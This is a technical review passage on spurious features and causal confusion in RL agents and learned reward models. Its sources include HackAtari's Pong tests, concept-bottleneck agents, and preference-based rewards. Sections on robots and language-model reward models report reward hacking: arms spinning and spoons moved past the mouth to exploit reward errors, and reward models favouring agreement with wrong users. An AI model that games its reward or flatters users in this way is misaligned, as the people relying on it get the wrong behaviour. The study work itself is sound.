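In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the other side misses. The computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its paddle nearly always shows how high the ball is. An agent can usually return the ball by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's. The opponent's paddle is a spurious feature like the wall in CoinRun, except that it moves.

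In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found causal confusion in an agent whose decisions a person can read. They gave the agent a list of the objects in the game and trained it with reward, then converted its policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In Pong, the tests compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball.

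They then tested agents trained on ordinary Pong in a version where the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary networks that learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. This result is ambiguous, because a network that has never seen a screen with only one paddle might play badly for that reason alone. A second version avoids this problem: the opponent stays visible but stands still after it returns the ball. While the ball travels towards the agent, the opponent's paddle therefore shows where the ball was, not where it is.

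*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for six training algorithms with this motionless opponent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with four of the algorithms scored between 18 and 20 in ordinary Pong and between −15 and −18 in the altered game. With a fifth algorithm, the score fell from 5 to −13. The agent trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that trains on many copies of a game at once, only fell from 9 to 6, so it seems to have depended much less on the opponent.

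Before these tests, the pixel agents had seemed sound. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, highlighted the ball and both paddles in Pong. These maps show which objects matter but not how the network uses them. An observer could easily conclude that the agent was watching the ball and trying to send it past the opponent, but the maps would look the same if it were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. The pixel maps of the CoinRun critic had a similar limit.

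### HackAtari's changes and the human comparison

The motionless opponent is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, which Blüml and colleagues built to find out whether Pong was an isolated case. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so their software changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Pong, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The same technique can recolour an object or remove an enemy without changing the rest of the game.

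The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations of them. The agents had trained only on the original games, and every type of agent did worse on average on the variations. To see how people would cope, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 participants online and analysed the results of 128, leaving out those who had technical trouble, stopped playing or didn't finish. Each person practised one of 15 original games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played one variation of it for 15.

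Scores in different games aren't comparable, so the researchers measured change relative to random play. If *A* is a player's lead over a random player in the original game and *A*′ is the lead in the altered one, then

change = (*A*′ − *A*) / |*A*|

A change of −100% means the player is no better than random. In Pong, a random player scores about −20.6. An agent whose score fell from 18 to −15 went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of −85%. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a change of +55%.

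Based on the published scores, the median change across the 15 games is −98% for agents trained with PPO (a common actor-critic algorithm), −83% for IMPALA, and about +100% for people. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA lost more than half its lead in 10. The table shows average scores in the original and altered versions of eight games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
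|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and motionless | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
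| River Raid: shooting restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist: police cars always in pursuit, robberies worth more | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

The agents often played much better than people before the games were altered, so even after a large drop they didn't always play worse. In altered Pong, the PPO agent did nearly as well as the human participants, and in altered Breakout, IMPALA still did far better than they did. The study therefore compares how well agents and people adapt to a change rather than which of them plays better.

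Even as a test of adaptation, the comparison favours people. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They had also already practised for about half an hour, and at least one of the instruction pages they saw before playing described the coming change. The averages are rough because only eight or nine people played each game. Practice might explain a small gain like the one in Breakout, but it is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold rise in Frostbite.

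### When an easier game is good evidence

An agent's score may drop in an altered game simply because the game is harder. Earlier work often couldn't rule this out because it tested Atari agents on more difficult versions of their games, where people would struggle too. Blüml and colleagues instead make the games easier, or at least no harder. They argue that if people maintain or improve their scores, difficulty can't explain the agents' failure, so the agents must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

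This works well for Pong. Making the opponent motionless leaves the ball, the controls and the scoring as they were, and the agent can still see everything a good player needs. It changes only the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle, which never determined where the ball was going.

It also works fairly well for Space Invaders, where shifting the shields by three pixels barely affects the game. Scores for agents trained with DQN, which learns the value of each action, fell from 4,173 to 475, although the PPO agent lost only about a fifth of its lead. The DQN agents' play must have depended on the exact position of the shields, but we can't tell from the score what they used the shields for.

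The colour changes are less convincing because people and agents didn't see the same change. People saw a red boxer in a colour picture, while the PPO agents saw the screen in greyscale, where the recoloured boxer may have stood out much less from its background. Similarly, some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents apparently couldn't see a red line at all. An agent that can't find its own boxer has lost a capability, but it isn't necessarily confused about what causes reward.

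The results for Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating blocks of ice, are hard to interpret for another reason. Keeping the blocks still made the game much easier for people, but it lowered a random player's score from 71 to 8. The change may also have made the game harder to play the way the agents did.

In River Raid, the player pilots a fighter jet and normally earns points by shooting targets. The altered version allows shooting only when there is no other way to avoid an obstacle, and the player can earn points by getting past enemies instead. An agent that had learned to shoot for points had correctly identified a cause of reward. The experimenters then removed that cause, so the agent's lower score isn't evidence of causal confusion.

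The altered versions of Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist aren't clearly easier. People lost about 37% of their lead in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, though Blüml and colleagues think fatigue may have contributed. In Bank Heist, constant pursuit makes the game harder, but larger rewards make up for it. HackAtari also stops the cars in Freeway and removes the enemies in Kangaroo, but those changes mainly concern what agents have learned about danger.

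People's scores answer the objection only indirectly, since a task can be easy for a person and hard for a network. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) instead compare the agent with other agents. They adapt the network that de Haan and colleagues used for imitation, so that a single network learns from reward how to act with every possible subset of the features. They then find situations that the agent values more highly than any it could reach in one step, set one feature to an unusual value, and run the agent from there. If the agent does badly but a policy that ignores some feature does well, the task was still feasible, and the agent probably failed because it relied on that feature. If every policy does badly, the change may have made the task too hard.

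Gajcin and Dusparic demonstrated this method in a taxi game and a small grid world with traffic. The method would take a lot of computation in a game with many objects, and a person still has to work out where in the game the problem occurs. Unlike the other experiments, it allows for a feature that misleads in one situation but matters in another. They give the example of a medical system that should disregard arm pain when treating a patient for a heart attack, but not when treating one for an arm injury.

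### What changes when the agent is given objects

A pixel network must locate the ball before it can respond to it. Supplying the objects directly removes that step and almost entirely prevents the drop in score when colours change. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that saw only "binary masks", plain shapes marking where each object was. The mask agent scored 96 in Boxing whether or not the boxer was red, and recolouring Breakout only lowered its score from 259 to 256. Recolouring River Raid cut the PPO pixel agent's score from 16,186 to 368, well below random play, but only reduced the mask agent's from 7,958 to 7,850. The mask agents had trained for a fifth as long, which may be why some of them scored lower in the unaltered games.

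They still failed on many of the changes to how a game works. The new Ms. Pac-Man maze reduced the mask agent's score from 4,227 to 548, probably because masks leave out the background and so don't show the walls. But in Pong, the mask agent scored 12 against the motionless opponent, far better than the pixel agents trained with PPO. It could have relied on the opponent's paddle, which its masks included, but it apparently did so less than the pixel agents.

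An older approach builds some knowledge of causes into the learning rule. In *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018) used a grid game where a star-shaped agent gains a point for each plus sign it touches and loses one for each minus sign. The agent receives each object's type and position relative to itself, such as "a plus sign, two squares up and one to the right", rather than an image. It learns a value for each combination of type, relative position and move, so what it learns about one plus sign applies to every other plus sign, anywhere on the grid.

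An ordinary version of this learner updates its values for every object whenever a reward arrives, so objects that had nothing to do with the reward share the credit, as the wall did in the coin game. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues changed two things:

- **Credit goes to the object the agent touched.** When the reward isn't zero, the learner updates only the value for an object in the same square as the agent.
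- **Nearby objects count for more.** To choose a move, the agent adds up the move's values for all the objects, dividing each by the square of the object's distance. A plus sign one square away therefore counts nine times as much as one three squares away.

The researchers trained the agent on one fixed layout and tested it, without further learning, on random layouts. Almost 100% of the objects it collected were plus signs. In earlier work, the figure was 70% for a similar symbolic learner without the two changes and 50% for DQN, the same as collecting objects at random. This measure ignores how many objects an agent collects, so an agent that picks up one plus sign and nothing else would score 100%. They point this out and also report total scores, but they had none for the two earlier systems in this test.

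The agent failed badly in one small test. It was trained on a layout with one plus sign and one minus sign, then moved to a layout where the same route led through the minus sign. It collected the minus sign first in every episode. In training, it had never moved up from below a minus sign. It learned values for specific combinations of position and move, so it had no general rule that minus signs are bad to touch.

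The contact rule also works only where touching something produces the reward. In Pong, the agent scores when the ball gets past the opponent on the far side of the screen, and its own paddle isn't touching anything at that moment. The learner succeeded in the grid game partly because its designers already knew how that game gives rewards.

In *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yi, Zhang and colleagues also gave their agent the object types. A program found objects in the images and sorted them into categories without human labels. The agent then processed each category with a separate network, on the reasoning that two zombies behave alike but a zombie and a cow don't. In Crafter, the simplified Minecraft, it earned an average return of 8.14, compared with 3.58 and 3.48 for two other object-based agents. In a simpler hunting game, it also handled combinations of objects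 it hadn't met in training. Categories help an agent apply what it has learned about one object to others like it, but they don't indicate which of two correlated categories produces the reward.

### Why an object list leaves the paddle and the ball linked

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) make this point about Pong in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. A list of objects gives the agent the ball's height and the opponent's height as two separate numbers, but the numbers are still almost equal throughout training. Suppose that the agent aims its paddle at a mixture of the two:

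target height = *w* × ball's height + (1 − *w*) × opponent's height

When both heights are about 120, the target is about 120 whatever the value of *w*, so ordinary games barely favour one value over another. Now suppose the opponent has stopped at 60 while the ball arrives at 120. The Pong paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches 8 pixels above and below its centre.

| Weight on the ball, *w* | Target height | Result |
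|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Returns the ball |
| 0.9 | 114 | Returns the ball |
| 0.5 | 90 | Misses by a wide margin |
| 0 | 60 | Misses by a wide margin |

A list of objects separates the ball from the opponent's paddle, but the learner still needs a reason to choose the right one. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agent may have wrongly chosen the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle is a steadier guide. This explanation is less certain for the agents that received object positions from the game's memory, where the flicker may not matter.

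### Removing a misleading concept by hand

The decision-tree agent that revealed the Pong problem is a concept-bottleneck agent, which means all its information must pass through a small set of concepts that a person can understand. The first stage lists the objects and their properties, and the second calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns from reward to choose actions based on these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree.

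A person can follow the tree's tests for any decision. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left flag, which is a sensible reason. In Pong, the same kind of inspection showed that the agent was using the distance between the paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. Their success also answers the objection that an invisible opponent makes the game too hard, since these agents never saw the opponent.

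Removing the opponent from the agents' list of objects did not lower their scores in ordinary play. These agents averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents that still had the opponent on their list and 16.4 for agents that learned from pixels. They scored by returning the ball at steep angles that are hard for the opponent to reach. Removing the opponent would hurt performance in a game where the best move depends on what the opponent is doing. Delfosse and colleagues also gave some agents an extra reward for staying level with the ball, and those agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

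In HackAtari, these agents' overall performance dropped by about 20%, the smallest drop of any type Blüml and colleagues tested. The decision-tree versions lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, but at least 30% in the other six. The 20% figure is an average of the middle half of all the results, so it doesn't reflect the worst failures.

The approach depends on a person who can recognise a misleading concept. That was easy in Pong, because the tree is readable and everyone knows a player should watch the ball, but it would be harder in a task that people don't understand well. The agents also received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues made 5% of detections fail and added errors of a few pixels, the network versions learned comparable policies in every game they tested except Kangaroo. Mazes remain a problem because the concepts describe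 objects, not walls or paths.

### Learning a game's causes from its memory

Dillies and colleagues try to find the causes without human judgement. Their program, COMET, builds a causal world model, a set of rules for how each part of a game changes from one moment to the next. It needs a recording of the game's screen and memory, and the researchers used one game played by a person, about 8,000 steps long.

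COMET first looks for a short formula that links each object on the screen to a number in memory. It might find that the ball's height is always one stored number minus 14. Then it looks for a formula that predicts how that number changes. If the number grows by the value of a second stored number at each step, the second number must be the ball's vertical speed, and COMET then looks for a rule for the speed. It repeats this until it has a rule for every number it has found. A language model then labels the numbers so that people can read the result.

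COMET was designed to correct the agents' mistake, but in Pong it made a very similar one. It correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. However, it also equated the speed of the opponent's paddle with the ball's vertical speed, because the two match in the vast majority of steps. The opponent actually moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above. COMET's search for formulas favours simple ones, so it missed this more complicated rule.

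An experimenter could settle the question by changing the ball's speed in memory. If the paddle doesn't immediately change speed to match, the simple rule is wrong. Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand to check COMET's rules, and plan to automate them. In Freeway, changing a stored number by hand had no effect on a car's speed, although COMET had included that number in a rule.

Reading the game's memory makes this possible, but a robot has no such record of the world around it. Dillies and colleagues reply that most agents train at least partly in simulators, where the memory is available. So far, they have shown models of Pong and Freeway, but not an agent that plays better by using such a model. The agent would have to plan with the model, since knowing what moves the ball isn't enough to decide where to put the paddle.

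### Concepts learned with help from a language model

A concept-bottleneck agent needs someone to define its concepts, and a definition that works in one game can fail in another. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In the underwater game Seaquest, height doesn't matter, and in a skiing game the relevant point is midway between two flags. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn these meanings while it plays.

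A language model first writes a short program defining each concept in general terms, such as a function that returns a high value when one object is to the left of another. The agent has its own small network for each concept, and reward adjusts these networks along with the rest of training. A penalty discourages them from moving too far from the language model's versions. Without it, the network for "left" could come to mean "right", because reward alone doesn't tie a network to the meaning of its label. But if the penalty is too strong, the agent keeps a general definition that may not suit the game. Shindo and colleagues can therefore reduce the penalty as training goes on.

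The learned concepts adapted to each game. In Kangaroo, "left of" was active in horizontal bands along the platforms, while in the skiing game it was active in a diagonal area above each flag, where a skier has to start turning.

The language model also writes the rules that use the concepts, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". These rules determine which objects the logical part of the agent uses, so the language model partly replaces the person who removed the opponent in Pong. Shindo and colleagues haven't tested whether it would leave out a misleading object, since none of their three games was Pong. Each agent also has an ordinary pixel network that shares control in the full game and isn't limited to the objects in the rules.

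The agents first learned the concepts by playing versions without enemies, where only major achievements such as reaching the baby kangaroo earned points. In these versions, they matched or outperformed agents with hand-written concepts. In the full games, which also had enemies and smaller rewards, the results were more mixed, and the agents that earned the most reward didn't always achieve the game's main goal.

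## Reward functions learned from human preferences

In CoinRun and Pong, the reward was correct throughout training. Many tasks have no such reward, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a gentle way to feed someone. Developers can instead show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the agent on the reward model's scores. Causal confusion can then arise in the reward itself. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, even an agent that learns perfectly from its scores will pursue the wrong thing.

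### How choices become scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the total rewards the model gives two behaviours, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(*r*(B)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the probability that a person prefers B is 0.88. Scores of 101 and 103 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

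Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. Suppose the model gives a box some points for being large and some for being red. The comparisons depend only on the sum of the two, so all of these models fit them equally well:

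| Points for large, points for red | Probability of choosing large red over small blue | Probability of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2, 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 0, 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The coin and the wall posed the same problem, but the reward of 10 fixed their total. Here, a bigger lead for the large red box always makes the recorded choices more probable, so the total can keep growing. If the points rise from 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, the probability of choosing the large blue box falls from 0.12 to 0.02. Longer training can therefore make a confused model assign a higher probability to the wrong choice.

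### Robots that score well and fail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers recorded 324 attempts by a well-trained robot, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program then used the task's true reward to pick the preferred attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, so the labels contained no mistakes. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs, trained a new robot on the model's scores for a million steps, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

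| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success after training on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward earned by the robot trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the robot trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

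In all three tasks, the reward model gave the less successful robot a higher score than the more successful one. The robots had learned to do what the reward model rated highly, so the ratings were at fault. In another task, Half Cheetah, the robot's own training failed instead. With the largest data set, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded only 33% of the time, and the reward model gave it a lower score (191) than the more successful robot (816). That reward model was roughly right, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly.

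In Feeding, the reward model learned the wrong relation between the spoon's position and the reward. The true reward falls with the spoon's distance from the mouth, so this part of it is −|*d*|, where *d* is the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The model learned *d* instead. The two are equal in front of the mouth, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached from there. But 30 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −30 and the learned reward is +30. The robot therefore received a higher learned reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head than for stopping at the mouth, where the reward is 0.

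The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun, even though the reward model had correctly rated a folded arm below one that reached the target in the test pairs. In the comparisons, reward was also slightly correlated with the speed of the joints, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.1 points. If speeds in the comparisons stay below 5, this adds less than half a point and rarely changes which attempt scores higher. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 10 points, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

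The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Its reward model had given too much weight to the movement of two joints and had learned a signed difference instead of a distance.

### Why the agent finds the mistakes

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, training the robot on the learned reward caused the distribution shift. The task stayed the same, unlike in the CoinRun tests.

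A reward model's score for any behaviour is the true reward plus an error. Training on human comparisons keeps this error small for the kinds of behaviour compared, but barely limits it for other kinds. An agent that maximises the score will favour behaviour with a large positive error, most likely behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover. As with image classifiers, held-out test data doesn't reveal these errors.

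Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot in situations like those in the preference comparisons. They trained a classifier to distinguish those situations from the ones the robot reached, then penalised the robot for reaching unfamiliar ones. Performance got worse, apparently because the robot could exploit the classifier's mistakes too.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 attempts from the latest version of the robot, compared them with each other and with older attempts, and continued training both the reward model and the robot. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed poorly. This is surprising, since the new comparisons included the behaviour that the robot was exploiting. They call the experiment preliminary, so a better way of choosing comparisons might still work.

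### What makes a learned reward worse

Tien and colleagues also varied what the reward model could observe and how they trained it.

- **Irrelevant features.** The true Reacher reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the force applied. Removing the joint angles, joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the robot did. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the main mistake there involved the spoon's position, which the model needed.
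- **Network size.** Larger reward networks gave steady gains only in Feeding with the largest data set. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training attempts, at a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233 for a smaller one. On the situations the robot later reached, it was further away, at 0.707 compared with 0.598.
- **Noisy choices.** The researchers simulated people who choose somewhat randomly, give less weight to early events, skip pairs in which both attempts are bad, or make a mistake 10% of the time. Robot performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. Random choice mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, and adding more of this noisy data seemed to make the robot worse.
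- **Hidden causes.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. With the food visible to the reward model, success in this experiment was 97.3%.

The result with hidden food was avoidable, since a robot that couldn't observe the food either still succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot can keep food on the spoon by moving steadily. Judging whether the food arrived requires more information than feeding does, so a designer who gives the reward model only what the robot needs may be giving it too little.

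In Itch Scratching, changes to the data, network and inputs were not enough until the researchers added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. The reward model already had the information to work this out, but scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network instead learned simpler correlations that held throughout an attempt.

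### Choosing comparisons and asking for reasons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to reduce reward confusion by choosing more informative comparisons from a fixed set of recordings. In several of their small grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water indicates success. A reward model that relies on the water would also reward an agent for standing still elsewhere.

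The method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, then asks questions until it can place that recording in a complete ranking. Ranking a new recording against 15 others takes about four questions. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, the method's average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for standard preference learning. The standard method's results varied widely because some runs learned the right goal and others the spurious one. The statistical evidence is modest because each method had only five runs. Every method did badly in a task where the agent had to find a particular door.

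Hwang and colleagues instead ask people why they prefer one attempt to the other. A language model turns the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents attempts. The reward model is then trained to predict the choice from how the two attempts differ along that direction, and discouraged from using any other difference.

They tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in the picking task was always red. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the right attempt higher. With standard training, the model was right in 54% of pairs, down from 98% before the swap. Training on a second task as well, in which the larger cube was always blue, raised this only to 60%, but adding reasons raised it to 82%.

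The difference was greater when the model received images. With standard training, it got only 16.7% of the swapped pairs right, well below chance, so it must have been following colour. With reasons and a second task, it got 70.7% right. Giving the standard methods more comparisons barely helped. People wouldn't have to explain every choice, since reasons for a quarter of the pairs still gave 78.3% accuracy in the version without images. However, a program generated the choices and the reasons, and real people may give vague or mistaken explanations.

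### Length, agreement and confidence in language models

Developers also train language models with reward models, which score written answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that length can become a spurious feature because annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones, which teaches the reward model to reward length.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer that another model had rewritten to be more than twice as long. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers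 had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user. They took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. They also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

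To remove the length bias, the researchers compared a reward model's internal representations of long and short correct answers and took the average difference as a "length direction". They then removed that direction from the representation of every answer. This reduced the length bias with little effect on overall accuracy. The same approach didn't work for agreement, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

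### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one feature can make an agent exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, with a penalty for each word fragment in its answers. The table compares the model before and after they introduced the penalty at its highest setting.

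| | No length penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in word fragments | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy where they started, which shows that the penalty caused the change. A likely explanation is that dropping expressions of doubt improves the score in two ways, since it shortens the answer and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from shorter answers.

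Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, and differ only in the language model the developer starts from. After training, the correction succeeds in one case, succeeds but shifts some of the bias in another, shifts the bias without improving the true reward in a third, and overcorrects in the last. Every score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward.

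To test a correction, researchers need to train a language model on the corrected reward, or use the reward to select from many answers, and then measure both quality and other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none for which all of this evidence was reported. They recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user, so a bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

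### Reward models built on causal ideas

Some newer methods try to make the reward model rely on causes without listing every spurious feature in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an intervention. A language model lists qualities that should make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. The training data also includes pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties, so that the reward model learns not to reward length or style when neither answer addresses the question.

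This method raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models rank answers, from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the improvement came from safety and reasoning, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 97.9% to 97.5%. The rewriting is an approximate intervention, because making an answer more accurate may also make it longer. The method also depends on the language model listing the right qualities.

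*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training limits how much information the part used for the reward can hold, and removes from the other part anything that predicts people's choices.

To test this method, they added a spurious feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Training on the altered data instead of unaltered data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, but lowered their model's by only 1.7 points.

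The part used for reward may not contain only causes. The planted phrase predicts people's choices in training, so the procedure could keep it there.

### When length really matters

Longer answers are sometimes better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes explicitly ask for longer ones. It therefore questions whether a reward model's scores should be completely uncorrelated with length.

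Suppose a detailed answer deserves 2 more points than a vague one and is usually 100 words longer. A perfectly accurate reward model will then tend to score longer answers higher. If a developer subtracts 2 points for every 100 words, the correlation between length and score will disappear, but the detailed answer will no longer score higher than the vague one. The correlation is spurious here because the detail makes the answer better. If the user asks for a 1,000-word essay, length itself is one of the causes of a good score.

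In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) propose a correction that adapts instead of treating all length as a bias. Another option is to test the effect of length directly, by adding words to an answer without changing its content. Fein and colleagues did roughly this with their mathematics problems. They required only that extra words not make a reward model choose a wrong answer over a correct one, not that scores be unrelated to length in general.

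The same difficulty affects features that seem safe to reward. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models to favour answers from which another network can infer the user's request. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But when a user asks for something dangerous, the signal can favour a harmful answer that addresses the request closely over a good refusal that looks off-topic. They therefore switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference.

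## How agents learn what to avoid, and why mistakes about harm persist

An agent that overestimates the reward from an object will usually go to it, receive less than it predicted and lower its estimate. If the agent instead overestimates the harm, it stays away, so its mistake can persist even when going to the object would provide plenty of evidence against it.

### Learning from a penalty

The simplest way to teach an agent about harm is to give it a negative reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) took 10 points from a simulated agent for every step it spent in a hazardous area. If every saw hangs under a red lamp, a penalty like this doesn't show the agent whether the saw or the lamp caused the harm.

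The size of the penalty is hard to choose. Grbic and Risi note that an agent may keep acting unsafely if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran into both problems in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, where an agent had to eat apples in an arena with no walls. Each apple earned 1 point. With a penalty of 1 for falling off the edge, the agent learned the task, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. With penalties of 5 and 10, training failed to converge.

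An agent can also forget a penalty. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put an agent on a simulated hill where it got more reward the higher it stood but fell off if it climbed too far. They trained it with DQN, which learns from a store of past experiences. The agent soon learned to stop short of the edge. Falls then became rare in its stored experience, the network lost what it had learned about them, and the agent went back to climbing until it fell. This cycle repeated throughout training.

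### A network that predicts catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues call their remedy intrinsic fear. It adds a second network that estimates the chance of an imminent catastrophe. Whenever the agent falls, the program copies the last few states before the fall into a danger store, which it keeps throughout training, and the earlier states into a safe store. The fear network learns to tell the two kinds apart, from batches drawn half from each store. Its output, between 0 and 1, then lowers the value that the agent learns for an action:

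target = reward + highest estimated value in the next state − λ × *F*(next state)

Here *F* is the fear network's output and λ, the fear factor, sets the weight of that output. On the hill, λ was 40, so a state with an *F* of 0.5 lost 20 points. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

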